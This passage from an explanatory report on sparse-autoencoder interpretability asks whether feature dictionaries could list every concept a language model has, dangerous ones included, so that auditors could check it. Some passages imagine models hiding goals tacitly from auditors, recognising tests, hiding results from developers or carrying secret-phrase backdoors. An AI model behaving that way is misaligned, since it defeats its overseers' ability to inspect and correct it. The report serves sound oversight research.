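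Unstable latents also seem to matter less to the model on average. They were active on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of each kind, taking four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower activity. Removing the unstable ones still had much less effect on the reconstruction and on the model's predictions. Automatic descriptions suggest that many unstable latents respond to fragments of spelling. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of their descriptions and 11% of those of stable latents. These averages don't rule out that a few unstable latents represent something important.

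Agreement between seeds is a useful check on a dictionary. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, the automatic descriptions could still score well, but a much smaller share of latents was stable across seeds. They also collected latents from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often, and used them to initialize a new SAE, which they trained briefly. It had few unstable latents and explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

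But agreement at one width does not make a list unique. The same objective can lead every training run to the same combinations, as in the example with colours and shapes, where the nine-latent dictionary scores better on that objective whatever the seed. Two auditors who each trained such a dictionary could agree on every entry, and neither would have an entry for "blue".

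## How many features does a model have?

Nobody knows how many features any large language model has. Researchers have published figures from tens of thousands to a billion, but most of these are counts of the latents in a dictionary, and the researchers chose that number before training the dictionary.

### The published numbers

The best-known figures come from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), for which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE that OpenAI researchers trained on a late layer of GPT-4 in 2024.

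| | Model | Latents trained | Dead | Alive (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

The share of dead latents rises steeply with width in Anthropic's dictionaries. The OpenAI results suggest that the cause is the training method, rather than the layer having only about 12 million features and leaving the remaining latents nothing to represent. When Gao and colleagues took no precautions, up to 90% of latents died, even on the much smaller GPT-2. They prevented most of this by starting each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, and by adding a term to the loss that trains dead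 latents to rebuild whatever the living ones have missed. With these changes, the GPT-4 dictionary had more living latents than Anthropic's widest one, although it was only half as wide.

The comparison is loose because the two dictionaries describe different models, but the number of live latents clearly depends on the training method. A low share of dead latents doesn't show that every latent matches a feature, because the added term pushes latents into use whether or not there is a feature for them.

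The number also depends on how much text the researchers check. Both teams called a latent dead if it stayed inactive for 10 million tokens. A latent that responds correctly to something mentioned once in 100 million tokens has about a 90% chance of being counted as dead.

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found "over 30 million features" in Claude 3 Sonnet. That figure includes every latent in the widest dictionary, even the 65% that were dead. He added that there may be "a billion or more concepts in even a small model", which he presented as a belief at Anthropic, not a measurement.

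Templeton and colleagues, who trained the dictionaries, had been more guarded. They wrote that they had no estimate of "how many features there are" and did not know how they would tell if they had found them all, "if that's even the right frame". They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short, even for the one layer they studied. They expected that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computation than training the model had.

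Current work often uses far smaller dictionaries. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how multilingual models settle on a language, uses SAEs with between ten thousand and a hundred thousand latents for recent Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. This does not mean that these models have a thousandth as many features as Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Four meanings of a count

A statement about the number of features can refer to at least four quantities:

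- **Latents trained.** This is the width.
- **Latents alive.** This depends on the training method and on the text that researchers use to check for activity.
- **Latents needed for a stated error.** This is the smallest width at which the reconstruction reaches a chosen accuracy.
- **Features the model uses.** Only this one is a fact about the model alone, and it is the number an auditor wants. Nobody has measured it for a large language model.

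An artificial example shows how far these can differ. Imagine a model that represents objects by four attributes, such as colour, shape, size and material, each with ten possible values. Each of the 40 values has its own direction of length 1, all 40 directions are perpendicular, and every object has exactly one value for each attribute. As with the coloured shapes in the previous section, several dictionaries rebuild every object perfectly:

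| Each latent stands for | Latents | Active on one object | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value, such as "blue" | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Two values, such as "blue square" or "small wooden" | 200 | 2 | 2.83 |
| All four values, such as "small blue wooden square" | 10,000 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE with 16,384 latents on this model, and 10,000 of them end up alive, one for each combination, because that solution has the smallest L1 penalty. The model uses only 40 features, and 40 latents would have been enough for a perfect reconstruction. Reporting the living latents as features would overstate the number by a factor of 250. Even 40 is debatable, since one could also say that the model has four features with ten values each.

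The number of latents needed for a given error depends on how many may be active at once. In the example, 40 latents are enough if four can be active, but the dictionary needs 10,000 if only one can.

How large the error looks also depends on how researchers measure it. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstruction from their 16 million latents and measured how well the model still predicted text. On a common scale, where 0% means setting the activations to zero, the model kept 98.2% of its performance. But its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. The second result suggests that the reconstruction lost a great deal of what GPT-4 had learned, though an auditor who saw only the first might think that 16 million latents were nearly enough.

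### How many could fit?

If researchers can't count features directly, they might hope to work out the number from the size of the model. Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities that the literature calls capacity. One comes from the theory of recovering sparse signals. If at most $k$ of $d$ features are active at once, and their directions are suitably spread out, a good decoder can recover them from a layer with $m$ dimensions when

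$$m \approx C\,k\,\log(d/k)$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the setting. Solving for the number of features gives $d \approx k\,e^{m/(Ck)}$ with a natural logarithm. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, and about 44 latents are active at once in its widest dictionary. Taking 44 as the value of $k$, the formula gives 1.7 billion features if $C$ is 1, and about 270,000 if $C$ is 2.

The answer is so sensitive because the constant is in an exponent. The value of $k$ is also uncertain, because a dictionary's L0 depends on the sparsity penalty researchers chose. And a layer with room for a billion features may hold far fewer.

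### Does the error level off?

If a model has a fixed number of features and wider dictionaries find more of them, one might expect the error to fall as the dictionary widens and level off once it has them all. The width at which the error levels off would be an estimate of the number of features.

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many widths, each until it stopped improving, and found no such width. The error followed a power law with a constant added,

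$$L(n) = a\,n^{-b} + e$$

where $n$ is the number of latents and $a$, $b$ and $e$ are constants fitted to the results. A curve of this kind falls smoothly and ever more slowly. Larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error also fell more slowly with width.

In the fit for GPT-4, the constant $e$ is about 0.20 with 32 active latents and 0.18 with 128, on a scale where 1 is the error from always predicting the average activation. Taken literally, this means that no dictionary with 32 active latents could reconstruct more than about 80% of the variance in GPT-4's activations, however wide it was.

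This can't be literally true. With unlimited width, a dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible activation vector and rebuild each vector perfectly with just that latent active. Gao and colleagues therefore expected no constant, but the fit was much worse without one. They suspect that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, some close to random noise. Error from the noisy components would fall so slowly with width that it would look constant over the range they tested.

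They checked this idea by training SAEs on random Gaussian vectors with 768 entries, which contain no features. The error still fell as the dictionaries widened, but with an exponent of about −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for the activations of GPT-2 Small. With these exponents, each doubling of the width cuts the part of the error that follows the power law by less than 3% for the random vectors and by 16% for GPT-2 Small.

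The gap between the exponents is good evidence that GPT-2's activations have structure that an SAE can exploit. But the error falls with width even for pure noise, so a falling error doesn't show that there are more features to find. Researchers could compare the rate of improvement with the rate for noise, but a real layer may contain both structure and noise, and nobody knows at what width an SAE would have captured all the structure.

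### One latent for every data point

In Dorrell's analysis of ideal dictionaries, if width were unlimited, splitting could continue until every data point had its own latent. This is one optimal solution because the L1 penalty favours one active latent over several.

A data point here is the activation vector for one token in the training text. Leask and colleagues trained their GPT-2 dictionaries on 300 million tokens, so an ideal dictionary for that text could have up to 300 million latents. Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens with GPT-4, so the limit there would be 40 billion. These limits measure the amount of text, so researchers could double them by doubling the text, without changing the model.

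The ideal dictionary can sometimes stop earlier. A latent can be active at any strength, so one latent can represent all the data points on the same ray (a half-line starting at the SAE's bias vector). Data points very close to the bias need no latent, because the penalty for representing them would be larger than the reduction in error. When Dorrell gave an SAE 30 latents for artificial data in the shape of a cross, only four ever activated, one for each arm. The example with four attributes has only 10,000 different objects, so splitting would stop at 10,000 latents.

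Dorrell also derives a test for whether a well-trained dictionary is wide enough. If no data point has a residual longer than a threshold set by the sparsity penalty, adding another latent cannot lower the loss. This is a real stopping point, but it depends on the penalty and the text. It is probably also far beyond any practical width, because a language model's activation vectors vary in so many ways that few would point in exactly the same direction. Gao and colleagues describe a dictionary of unlimited width with one active latent as "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

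Some features may have no natural number of latents even at ordinary widths. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle, the shape that some models may use for the days of the week. SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents all tiled the circle, with each latent responding to one arc, and the loss fell slightly as the arcs became shorter. A common curved feature could therefore use up latents that might have found rarer features. In a simulation with one curved feature and a great many ordinary ones, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features. But when the researchers let the points' distance from the circle's centre vary, which they consider more realistic, adding latents stopped helping at about two per dimension, or four for a loop in a plane. They leave open which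 case describes real models, but they found few latents with nearly identical neighbours in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, which is some evidence against tiling on a large scale.

### Choosing a width by description length

Another way to pick a width is to ask which dictionary describes the activations in the fewest bits, as in *Interpretability as Compression* (2024). Describing an activation vector means listing the active latents and their strengths. It takes $\log_2 D$ bits to name one latent out of $D$, and a further $B$ bits to give its strength, so the description length is at most roughly

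$$\text{DL} = L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

With 7 bits per feature strength, an SAE for GPT-2 uses 1,405 bits to describe each token. Listing all 768 entries of the activation vector at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. The SAE's description is shorter but also less accurate, so a fair comparison between SAEs holds the reconstruction error fixed.

At the opposite extreme is a dictionary with one latent for every possible input text. Only one latent is active for any input, but naming it takes a lot of information. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and accepts up to 1,024 at a time, so naming one of its longest inputs takes about 16,000 bits. The dictionary that needs the least information should therefore lie between the extremes. *Interpretability as Compression* also looks for this minimum in SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits, comparing settings that give the same error.

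This criterion penalizes width only weakly, because the penalty grows with the logarithm of the width. In the example with four attributes, the formula gives 49 bits per object for the 40 separate values, 29 for the 200 pairs, and 20 for the 10,000 full combinations. The criterion therefore selects the full combinations, although the model has only 40 features.

The result can change if the description has to include the dictionary itself. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) uses a training objective with a separate penalty for each dictionary entry used, which one can read as the description length added by introducing that entry. Suppose each direction in the example has 768 numbers of 8 bits each, so storing it takes 6,144 bits. The 40 separate values then give the shortest total description for datasets of up to about 49,000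 objects, the 200 pairs for larger datasets of up to about 6.7 million, and the 10,000 combinations for anything larger. The best width for the same model therefore depends on the amount of data.

A better code would avoid this problem by using the fact that every object has exactly one value for each attribute, always at the same strength. It would need only about 13 bits per object with any of the three dictionaries, so the smallest dictionary would give the shortest total description however much data there was. But only someone who already knew about the four attributes could design such a code. Description length is a principled way to choose between dictionaries for a given purpose, but the resulting width depends on the researcher's choices of error, data and code.

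### A test with a known number of features

Even an SAE with the correct width may not find the features. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) created artificial data from 256 feature directions in 64 dimensions, with between four and eight features active at once on average. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs on this data, 180 with exactly 256 latents and 20 with 512. An SAE succeeded only if every feature had its own latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 between the feature's direction and the latent's.

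None of the 200 runs succeeded. Across them, only 0.42% of the features had a matching latent, although the SAEs rebuilt the data almost perfectly. Plascencia compared the two widths for one setting of the data and the penalty, and found matches for 0.1% of features with 256 latents, the true number of features, and 3.6% with 512. Training one group of SAEs for twice as long made almost no difference. A further 3,300 runs with a more common training procedure also produced no success, although a third of these SAEs had only 128 latents, too few to succeed.

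This is clear evidence that a small error at the right width doesn't show that a dictionary is correct. It is weaker evidence about the SAEs that researchers use in practice. Plascencia tested only the plain design with an L1 penalty, and those SAEs averaged about 75 to 123 active latents at once. The data had only 64 dimensions, and with more active latents than dimensions, a dictionary can rebuild almost anything without finding its structure. The GPT-2 dictionaries, by contrast, have about 44 active latents in 768 dimensions. SAEs also do better in easier conditions. In an experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues with 100 known features, SAEs found the 80 with generic directions almost every time.

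### Can a model know something without a feature for it?

Models can recall things for which their dictionaries have no latent, which is one reason to expect many undiscovered features. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, could name London boroughs that had no latent of their own even in the widest dictionary. This reasoning holds only if a model needs a feature for each thing it can recall, and there are reasons to doubt that it does.

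A model can identify something by combining features. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. A model with these two features could talk about the city without having a third feature for it.

Some knowledge may have no representation in the activations at all. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit from tacit representation. Knowledge is explicit if some part of a system stands for it, as a cell in a spreadsheet can stand for a month's sales. It is tacit if no part stands for it but the parts together make the system behave correctly. A chess program could look up a stored rule about how knights move, or it could have a collection of small mechanisms that together produce only legal knight moves. A program that searches many moves ahead may rank one move above another because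 of thousands of positions it has examined, and no single variable needs to hold the reason.

If language models have much tacit knowledge, a complete list of their features would leave out some of what they know and can do. This would be a serious problem for enumerative safety, because goals could be tacit too. A bacterium behaves in ways that help it reproduce, but it doesn't represent reproduction as a goal. A model might similarly pursue some end through many separate habits that each look harmless alone, so an auditor could check every feature without finding the goal.

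A list could also contain features that auditors can't interpret from the text that activates them. For example, a model that repeats an internal step may need to track how many repetitions it has done. A feature for that count would matter to the computation but might not match any property of the text. An auditor could then understand it only by studying the mechanism that uses it.

But there is strong evidence that models represent many concepts explicitly. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they held it at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Another latent responded to errors in computer code. Raising it made the model report an error in code that had none, and lowering it made the model predict the output of faulty code as if the fault were absent. In both cases, the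 effect on the model's behaviour matched the meaning the researchers had inferred from the text that activated the latent. The stitching experiments also support explicit representation, because they showed that narrow dictionaries had missed something present in the activations.

The structure of language models also somewhat favours explicit representation. If an early layer detects that a passage is about Paris and a later layer uses this information, the activations between them have to carry it in some form, though not necessarily as one direction with one strength. The argument doesn't apply to facts that are stored in the model's weights but not currently in use, or to tendencies that arise from how the layers transform their inputs.

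These findings are enough to show that a model represents a particular concept, since that takes only one well-tested feature. Enumerative safety depends on the much stronger claim that every dangerous tendency has a feature, which no number of successful examples can establish.

Training a wider dictionary wouldn't by itself show whether the model has a feature for a particular fact. A new latent for the fact might correspond to a feature that the narrower dictionary had missed. But a wide enough dictionary will have a latent for almost any recurring pattern, including combinations that the model handles through separate features. Researchers would still need to edit the latent's direction and see whether the model's answers changed for that fact alone.

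## Would the list include rare and dangerous concepts?

Dictionaries do contain dangerous concepts. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found latents related to lying, power-seeking, security flaws in code and the production of biological weapons. They cautioned against reading too much into this, because a model can have a latent for lying without ever lying. Their dictionaries also had gaps, mostly for concepts that were rare in the training text. If the most dangerous concepts are also rare, the list will tend to lack the entries that an auditor most needs.

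### Searching for known concepts

Nobody has a list of Claude 3 Sonnet's features to check a dictionary against, so in 2024 Templeton and colleagues chose concepts the model should know and looked for a latent for each one.

1. They gave the model a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents were active on the last token.
2. They took the five most active latents and had Sonnet describe what each one responds to.
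3. A person read the descriptions and judged whether any of them gave the concept, or some part of it, as the main thing that the latent responds to.

A latent for mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman did not count. One for mid-20th-century physicists, "especially" Feynman, only just did.

Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the widest dictionary, with about 12 million live latents, had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. It had eleven latents for San Francisco, while the narrowest dictionary had one. Some of the extra latents therefore covered a familiar subject in finer detail, a pattern Leask and colleagues later found in GPT-2.

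The test could have missed some latents, because nearly 300 could be active on a token and the team examined only five. A latent might also exist but fail to activate on the phrase. The 60% figure is therefore a rough estimate.

To see which concepts were missing, the team tested the names of chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 names in each group. They estimated how common each name was by searching for it in text similar to the SAEs' training data. This method overcounts a few names that have other meanings, such as "lead". In all four groups, common names were more likely to have a latent, and wider dictionaries had latents for rarer names.

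In all three dictionaries, a concept also became more than 50% likely to have a latent once its frequency passed a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the widest dictionary, that threshold was a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. When the team rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

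Rarity causes gaps in dictionaries for images too. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares latents with people's labels for photographs of birds. Very few of the birds had purple underparts, and the SAE had no latent for that property. The paper also shows that automated scores for how well latents match labelled concepts can mislead. Even an untrained SAE scores higher as its dictionary grows, because more latents might match by chance. This is less of a problem for the Sonnet test, since a person had to accept a description of what the latent responds to.

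### Why common concepts come first

Michaud and colleagues give a simple explanation for the pattern. Suppose that each feature is either present or absent, and that a feature without a latent adds 1 to the loss whenever it is present. Giving it a latent removes this error but costs a sparsity penalty of $\lambda$. For a feature present on a fraction $p$ of tokens, the latent therefore lowers the average loss by

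$$p - p\lambda = p\,(1-\lambda)$$

This saving is largest for the most common features, so the best dictionary with $N$ latents covers the $N$ most common ones. In real activations, a feature's strength matters too. Because the error is squared, a feature three times as strong when present counts roughly as much as one nine times as common.

The rule found in Sonnet would follow if concepts obey Zipf's law, as Templeton and colleagues tentatively suggest. Under this law, the $n$th most common concept has a frequency of about $c/n$ for some constant $c$. A dictionary with $N$ latents then covers concepts down to a frequency of about $c/N$, which matches the rule if $c$ is slightly below 1.

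Coverage would grow more slowly than this if common curved features used up many of the latents. Michaud and colleagues show that the number of features found may then grow only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, where $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$. The exponent $\alpha$ describes how fast frequencies fall from common features to rare ones, and $\beta$ describes how fast the error on one feature falls as it gets more latents. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, values that appear in their simulations and toy experiments, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only five times as many features. They don't know whether real SAEs behave this way.

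### A concept seen once in a billion tokens

By the Sonnet rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live latents to have an even chance of containing a separate entry for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. If 65% of latents die, as in Anthropic's widest dictionary, researchers would have to train nearly 2.9 billion latents (1 billion ÷ 0.35).

They would also need more text. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a feature to learn it, the text required grows in proportion to the number of features. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so it would grow with the square of the dictionary's size.

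| | Live latents | Latents trained | Training text | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widest Sonnet dictionary | 12 million | 34 million | 1× | 1× |
| Once in a billion, no dead latents | 1 billion | 1 billion | 83× | 2,500× |
| Once in a billion, 65% dead | 1 billion | 2.9 billion | 83× | 7,100× |

These estimates cover one layer and assume that a rule observed between 1 million and 12 million live latents still holds for a dictionary about 80 times larger. Storage would also be a problem. In Gemma 2 2B, each latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector of 2,304 numbers each, so 2.9 billion latents would take about 13 trillion numbers, compared with fewer than 3 billion for the model itself.

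A wide dictionary is of little use without enough training text. The public Gemma Scope SAEs that have between 16,384 and 524,288 latents were trained on 4 to 8 billion tokens. A concept that occurs once per billion tokens would appear four to eight times, on average, in that much text. Leask and colleagues trained their GPT-2 dictionaries on 300 million tokens, so there is about a 74% chance that such a concept never appeared.

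### Why a dangerous concept might be rare

Many dangerous concepts are common. An SAE trained on web text gets plenty of examples of deception from novels and of violence from the news. The rarer concepts are likely to be specific ones, such as a model's recognition that its developers are testing it, or a plan to hide a result from them. Most web text is about people, and little of it describes an AI system in either situation.

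This has already happened with refusal. Chat models often refuse harmful requests, but ordinary web text contains few passages in which an assistant does so. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Kissane and colleagues in which SAEs trained on web-style text had no latents for refusal, while SAEs trained on chats did. This also helps to settle whether a latent can be missing when the model does have the feature. The Sonnet tests left that open because Sonnet and its SAEs had learned from similar mixtures of text, so a missing latent might have meant that the model itself lacked the feature. With refusal, changing only the SAE's training text was enough to make refusal latents appear.

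A concept's rarity in the training text is also a poor guide to how often it will matter once people use the model. If a service processes a trillion tokens a day, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would come up about a thousand times a day, even if it were no more common there than on the web. Some users will seek out dangerous subjects. Someone who trains a model to misbehave when given a secret phrase will probably choose a phrase that ordinary text doesn't contain.

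### Missing latents and missing information

A dictionary can lack a latent for a concept and still preserve the information about it. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a dictionary with no latent for New York City could still rebuild the activation for the city by combining latents for large non-capital cities and for places in New York State.

This helps reconstruction, because later layers receive what they need, but it helps an auditor much less. The auditor would find two harmless entries in the list and nothing to connect them. The pair is also ambiguous, since Buffalo is a large city in New York State but not a capital. Twelve million latents form about 72 trillion pairs, so nobody could read through the combinations instead.

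An auditor could watch which latents are active together while the model processes a text. But this reveals a dangerous combination only if the auditor already has a text that produces it, and the purpose of the list was to avoid depending on such examples. Also, if existing latents rebuild the activation accurately, the residual is small, so the auditor can't use it to detect that an entry is missing.

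### Structure in the residual

When the existing latents can't stand in for a missing one, part of the activation ends up in the residual. Researchers call what dictionaries leave out "dark matter". In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the residuals of public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

They first tested how well a linear map could predict the residual from the original activation. Suppose a dictionary has no latent for the London borough of Enfield, but the model has a direction for it. Whenever the text mentions Enfield, the residual contains that direction. A linear map can calculate the strength of the direction from the activation and reproduce that part of the residual. If the residual were random noise, or depended on the activation in a more complicated way, the map would fail.

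The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the residual, depending on the SAE. The residual's squared length was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained. The reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the real activations, but the map did more than correct for this. If it had only corrected the length, its prediction would have had a cosine similarity near 1 with the activation, but the similarity was about 0.5.

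The predictable part of the residual shrinks as dictionaries widen, as expected if it contains features that wider dictionaries learn. The unpredictable part stayed roughly constant across widths in the middle layers of the two Gemma models, with about the same number of active latents. If the trend continues, no increase in width would remove the unpredictable part.

Wider dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as narrower ones. Multiplying a small SAE's error on each token by a single constant gave a good prediction of a larger SAE's error on that token. An auditor could therefore find passages that the dictionaries describe badly without training a wider one, but couldn't tell from the size of an error what is missing.

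Engels and colleagues have some evidence that the unpredictable part of the residual contains fewer missing features than the predictable part. They trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the predictable part, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on interpretability. The differences are small, so the unpredictable part may still contain some features. It also affects the model's predictions, since both parts contributed to the loss in prediction quality roughly in proportion to their size.

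Attempts to shrink the unpredictable part had limited success. Replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best latents reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but barely changed the unpredictable part. The outputs of SAEs for earlier parts of the network predicted 4% to 14% of it.

None of this measures coverage of very rare concepts. The experiments used about 247,000 activations, and a sample of that size has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

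Some gaps may come from the design of the SAE rather than its width. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that each type of encoder favours concepts arranged in a particular way. It tests several types on concepts that occupy different numbers of dimensions and on concepts that no linear boundary can separate. Different SAEs recovered different concepts, and a new design found some that the others had missed. Widening one of the older designs might never have found them.

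### Training on one subject

If a concept is too rare in general text, researchers can train the SAE on text where it is more common. Suppose a subject makes up one token in a thousand of general text, and a concept within it appears once in a billion tokens overall. In text about that subject, the concept appears once in a million tokens. If the Sonnet rule still holds, the SAE would need a million live latents, rather than a billion, to have an even chance of containing an entry for the concept.

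Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, developed a method for capturing rare concepts with SAEs. They start with a small set of examples, search a large body of text for similar passages, and continue training an existing SAE on what they find. For physics, they began with 9,200 tokens from research papers, retrieved 13.9 million tokens of related web text, and continued training a 16,384-latent SAE for the first Gemma 2B model on that text.

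To measure coverage, they listed the ten tokens that each latent promoted most strongly in the model's output, then counted how many of the tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialised SAE covered far more of the rare tokens, many of them physics terms, than an SAE trained further on general web text. This method measures coverage of words rather than concepts, because a latent can promote a rare word without representing its meaning.

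In their other, more practical test, they trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so that it could succeed by detecting gender. They then disabled the latents most responsible for detecting gender and tested the classifier on men and women in both jobs. The table gives its lowest accuracy among the four groups, which was 24.4% before any latents were disabled.

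| SAEs used | Latents per SAE | Accuracy on the worst group | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 32,768 | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 32,768 | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut down | 4,096 | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, cut down | 4,096 | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The specialised SAEs had learned from 8 million tokens of text similar to five example biographies. At full width, they had 908 latents active above a small threshold on this task, compared with 602 for the general ones. Even the specialised SAEs with 4,096 latents did slightly better than general ones eight times as wide. But retraining the classifier removed nearly all of the performance difference at full width. The result shows that relevant training text helps, but because gender is a common concept, it doesn't show that the method finds rare, dangerous concepts.

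O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than the general Gemma Scope SAEs. They left a smaller residual, and a linear map could predict less of it. They had latents for infectious mononucleosis and the sense of taste, while examples from a general SAE included latents for the word "often" and forms of "get".

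This evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion O'Neill and colleagues draw from it, that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. A smaller and less predictable residual suggests that fewer common features are missing, but a missing feature for a medical condition mentioned once in the dataset would barely affect the residual. O'Neill and colleagues also had no independent list of medical concepts to check the dictionary against.

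The larger difficulty for an audit is that someone has to choose which subject a specialised SAE will cover. Muhamed and colleagues note that an SAE built from unrepresentative starting examples could miss important concepts. A specialised SAE is most useful for known dangers, but one reason for listing features was to find dangers that nobody had thought of.

### Training methods that favour rare features

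Changing the training objective can help rare features without requiring anyone to name them. Muhamed and colleagues replace the average loss over $N$ examples with a "tilted" loss:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t\mathcal{L}_i}\right)$$

When $t$ is close to zero, the tilted loss is almost the ordinary average. As $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Suppose three examples have a loss of 1 and a fourth, which contains a rare concept, has a loss of 5. The average is 2, but the tilted loss is about 3.7 with $t = 1$ and 4.9 with $t = 10$, so training concentrates on the fourth example.

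In a small test on children's stories, tilted training lowered the largest errors but slightly raised the average error. In the physics experiment, stronger tilting also shifted more of the dictionary's coverage towards rare tokens. But tilted training tends to produce latents that respond to more things, so they are better for noticing a rare concept than for controlling it precisely. It also can only emphasise examples in the training text.

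*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different obstacle, the slow learning of rare features. Training corrects a latent's direction only on tokens where the latent is active, so the average correction for a rare feature is small. The paper's idealised analysis implies that if the frequencies of 16,384 features follow Zipf's law, plain gradient descent takes at least 16,384 times as long to learn in its slowest direction as in its fastest. Adam, which is used to train most SAEs, reduces this minimum ratio to 128. The paper's own method, BeFOND, rescales the corrections to cancel the effect of frequency.

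Vafaii and colleagues tested BeFOND on artificial data with 16,384 known features, using a dictionary of the same width. It detected the rarest quarter of the features better than the standard SAEs did. The standard SAEs had one latent available for every feature, so width alone did not explain their failures. On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers measured how well latents detect concepts and support precise edits, which doesn't show how many rare concepts the dictionary covers.

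BeFOND may reduce the amount of text needed. Its single latents, trained on about 6 million tokens, detected concepts as accurately as those of a Gemma Scope SAE trained on 8 billion, though BeFOND uses more computation per token. But no training method can learn a concept from text that doesn't contain it, so a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would still require billions of tokens of general text or a targeted search.

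### What does "comprehensive" mean in Safe-SAIL?

The closest thing to a published list of dangerous features is in *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a project led by Alibaba researchers that first appeared in 2025. The team trained SAEs on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, and published descriptions of 1,758 safety-related features (latents, in this report's terms) in four domains: pornography, politics, violence and terror.

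To find them, the researchers wrote queries about each domain and had a language model rewrite each one without the dangerous concept, changing as little else as possible. This gave 10,000 pairs of queries. They kept latents that were active on enough of the original queries and on few of the rewritten ones. A reasoning model then described each of these latents from the text that activated it.

The number of safety latents depended heavily on sparsity. The table compares SAEs for the feedforward network of layer 17, all with about 20,000 latents.

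| Active latents per token | Reconstruction error | Safety latents found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The most accurate SAE yielded no safety latents, although all the SAEs were trained on the same model. An auditor who chose the SAE with the lowest error would therefore have had no safety latents to list. Weng and colleagues suggest that as SAEs become less sparse, fewer of their latents represent small subjects such as safety. The researchers kept the ratio of latents to dimensions fixed, so the experiment doesn't show what a wider dictionary would have added.

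They describe their collection of SAEs as "comprehensive". It is broader than earlier releases, which usually came with descriptions for only a small set of latents. It covers several network depths and sparsity levels, and it includes scores for the descriptions. But it is not comprehensive enough for enumerative safety, which requires that no dangerous feature be missing.

The selection process makes omissions likely even within the four domains. A latent for something that appears in very few test queries will be active on very few of them, so it may fall below the cut-off. The total also isn't a count of distinct concepts, because the same concept can have a latent in more than one layer. The 309 pornography latents, for example, come from five layers.

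Many of the descriptions are also imprecise. Weng and colleagues had a model predict each latent's activity from its description, and they counted a description as good enough if the predictions had a correlation above 0.2 with the real activity. About 80% of their best explainer's descriptions passed, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation in activity.

The four domains concern the topic of a conversation more than what the model might do. An auditor could use the list to find latents that respond to terrorism or sexual content. But the list has no category for deceiving a user or evading oversight, two of the dangers that first led researchers to propose listing features.

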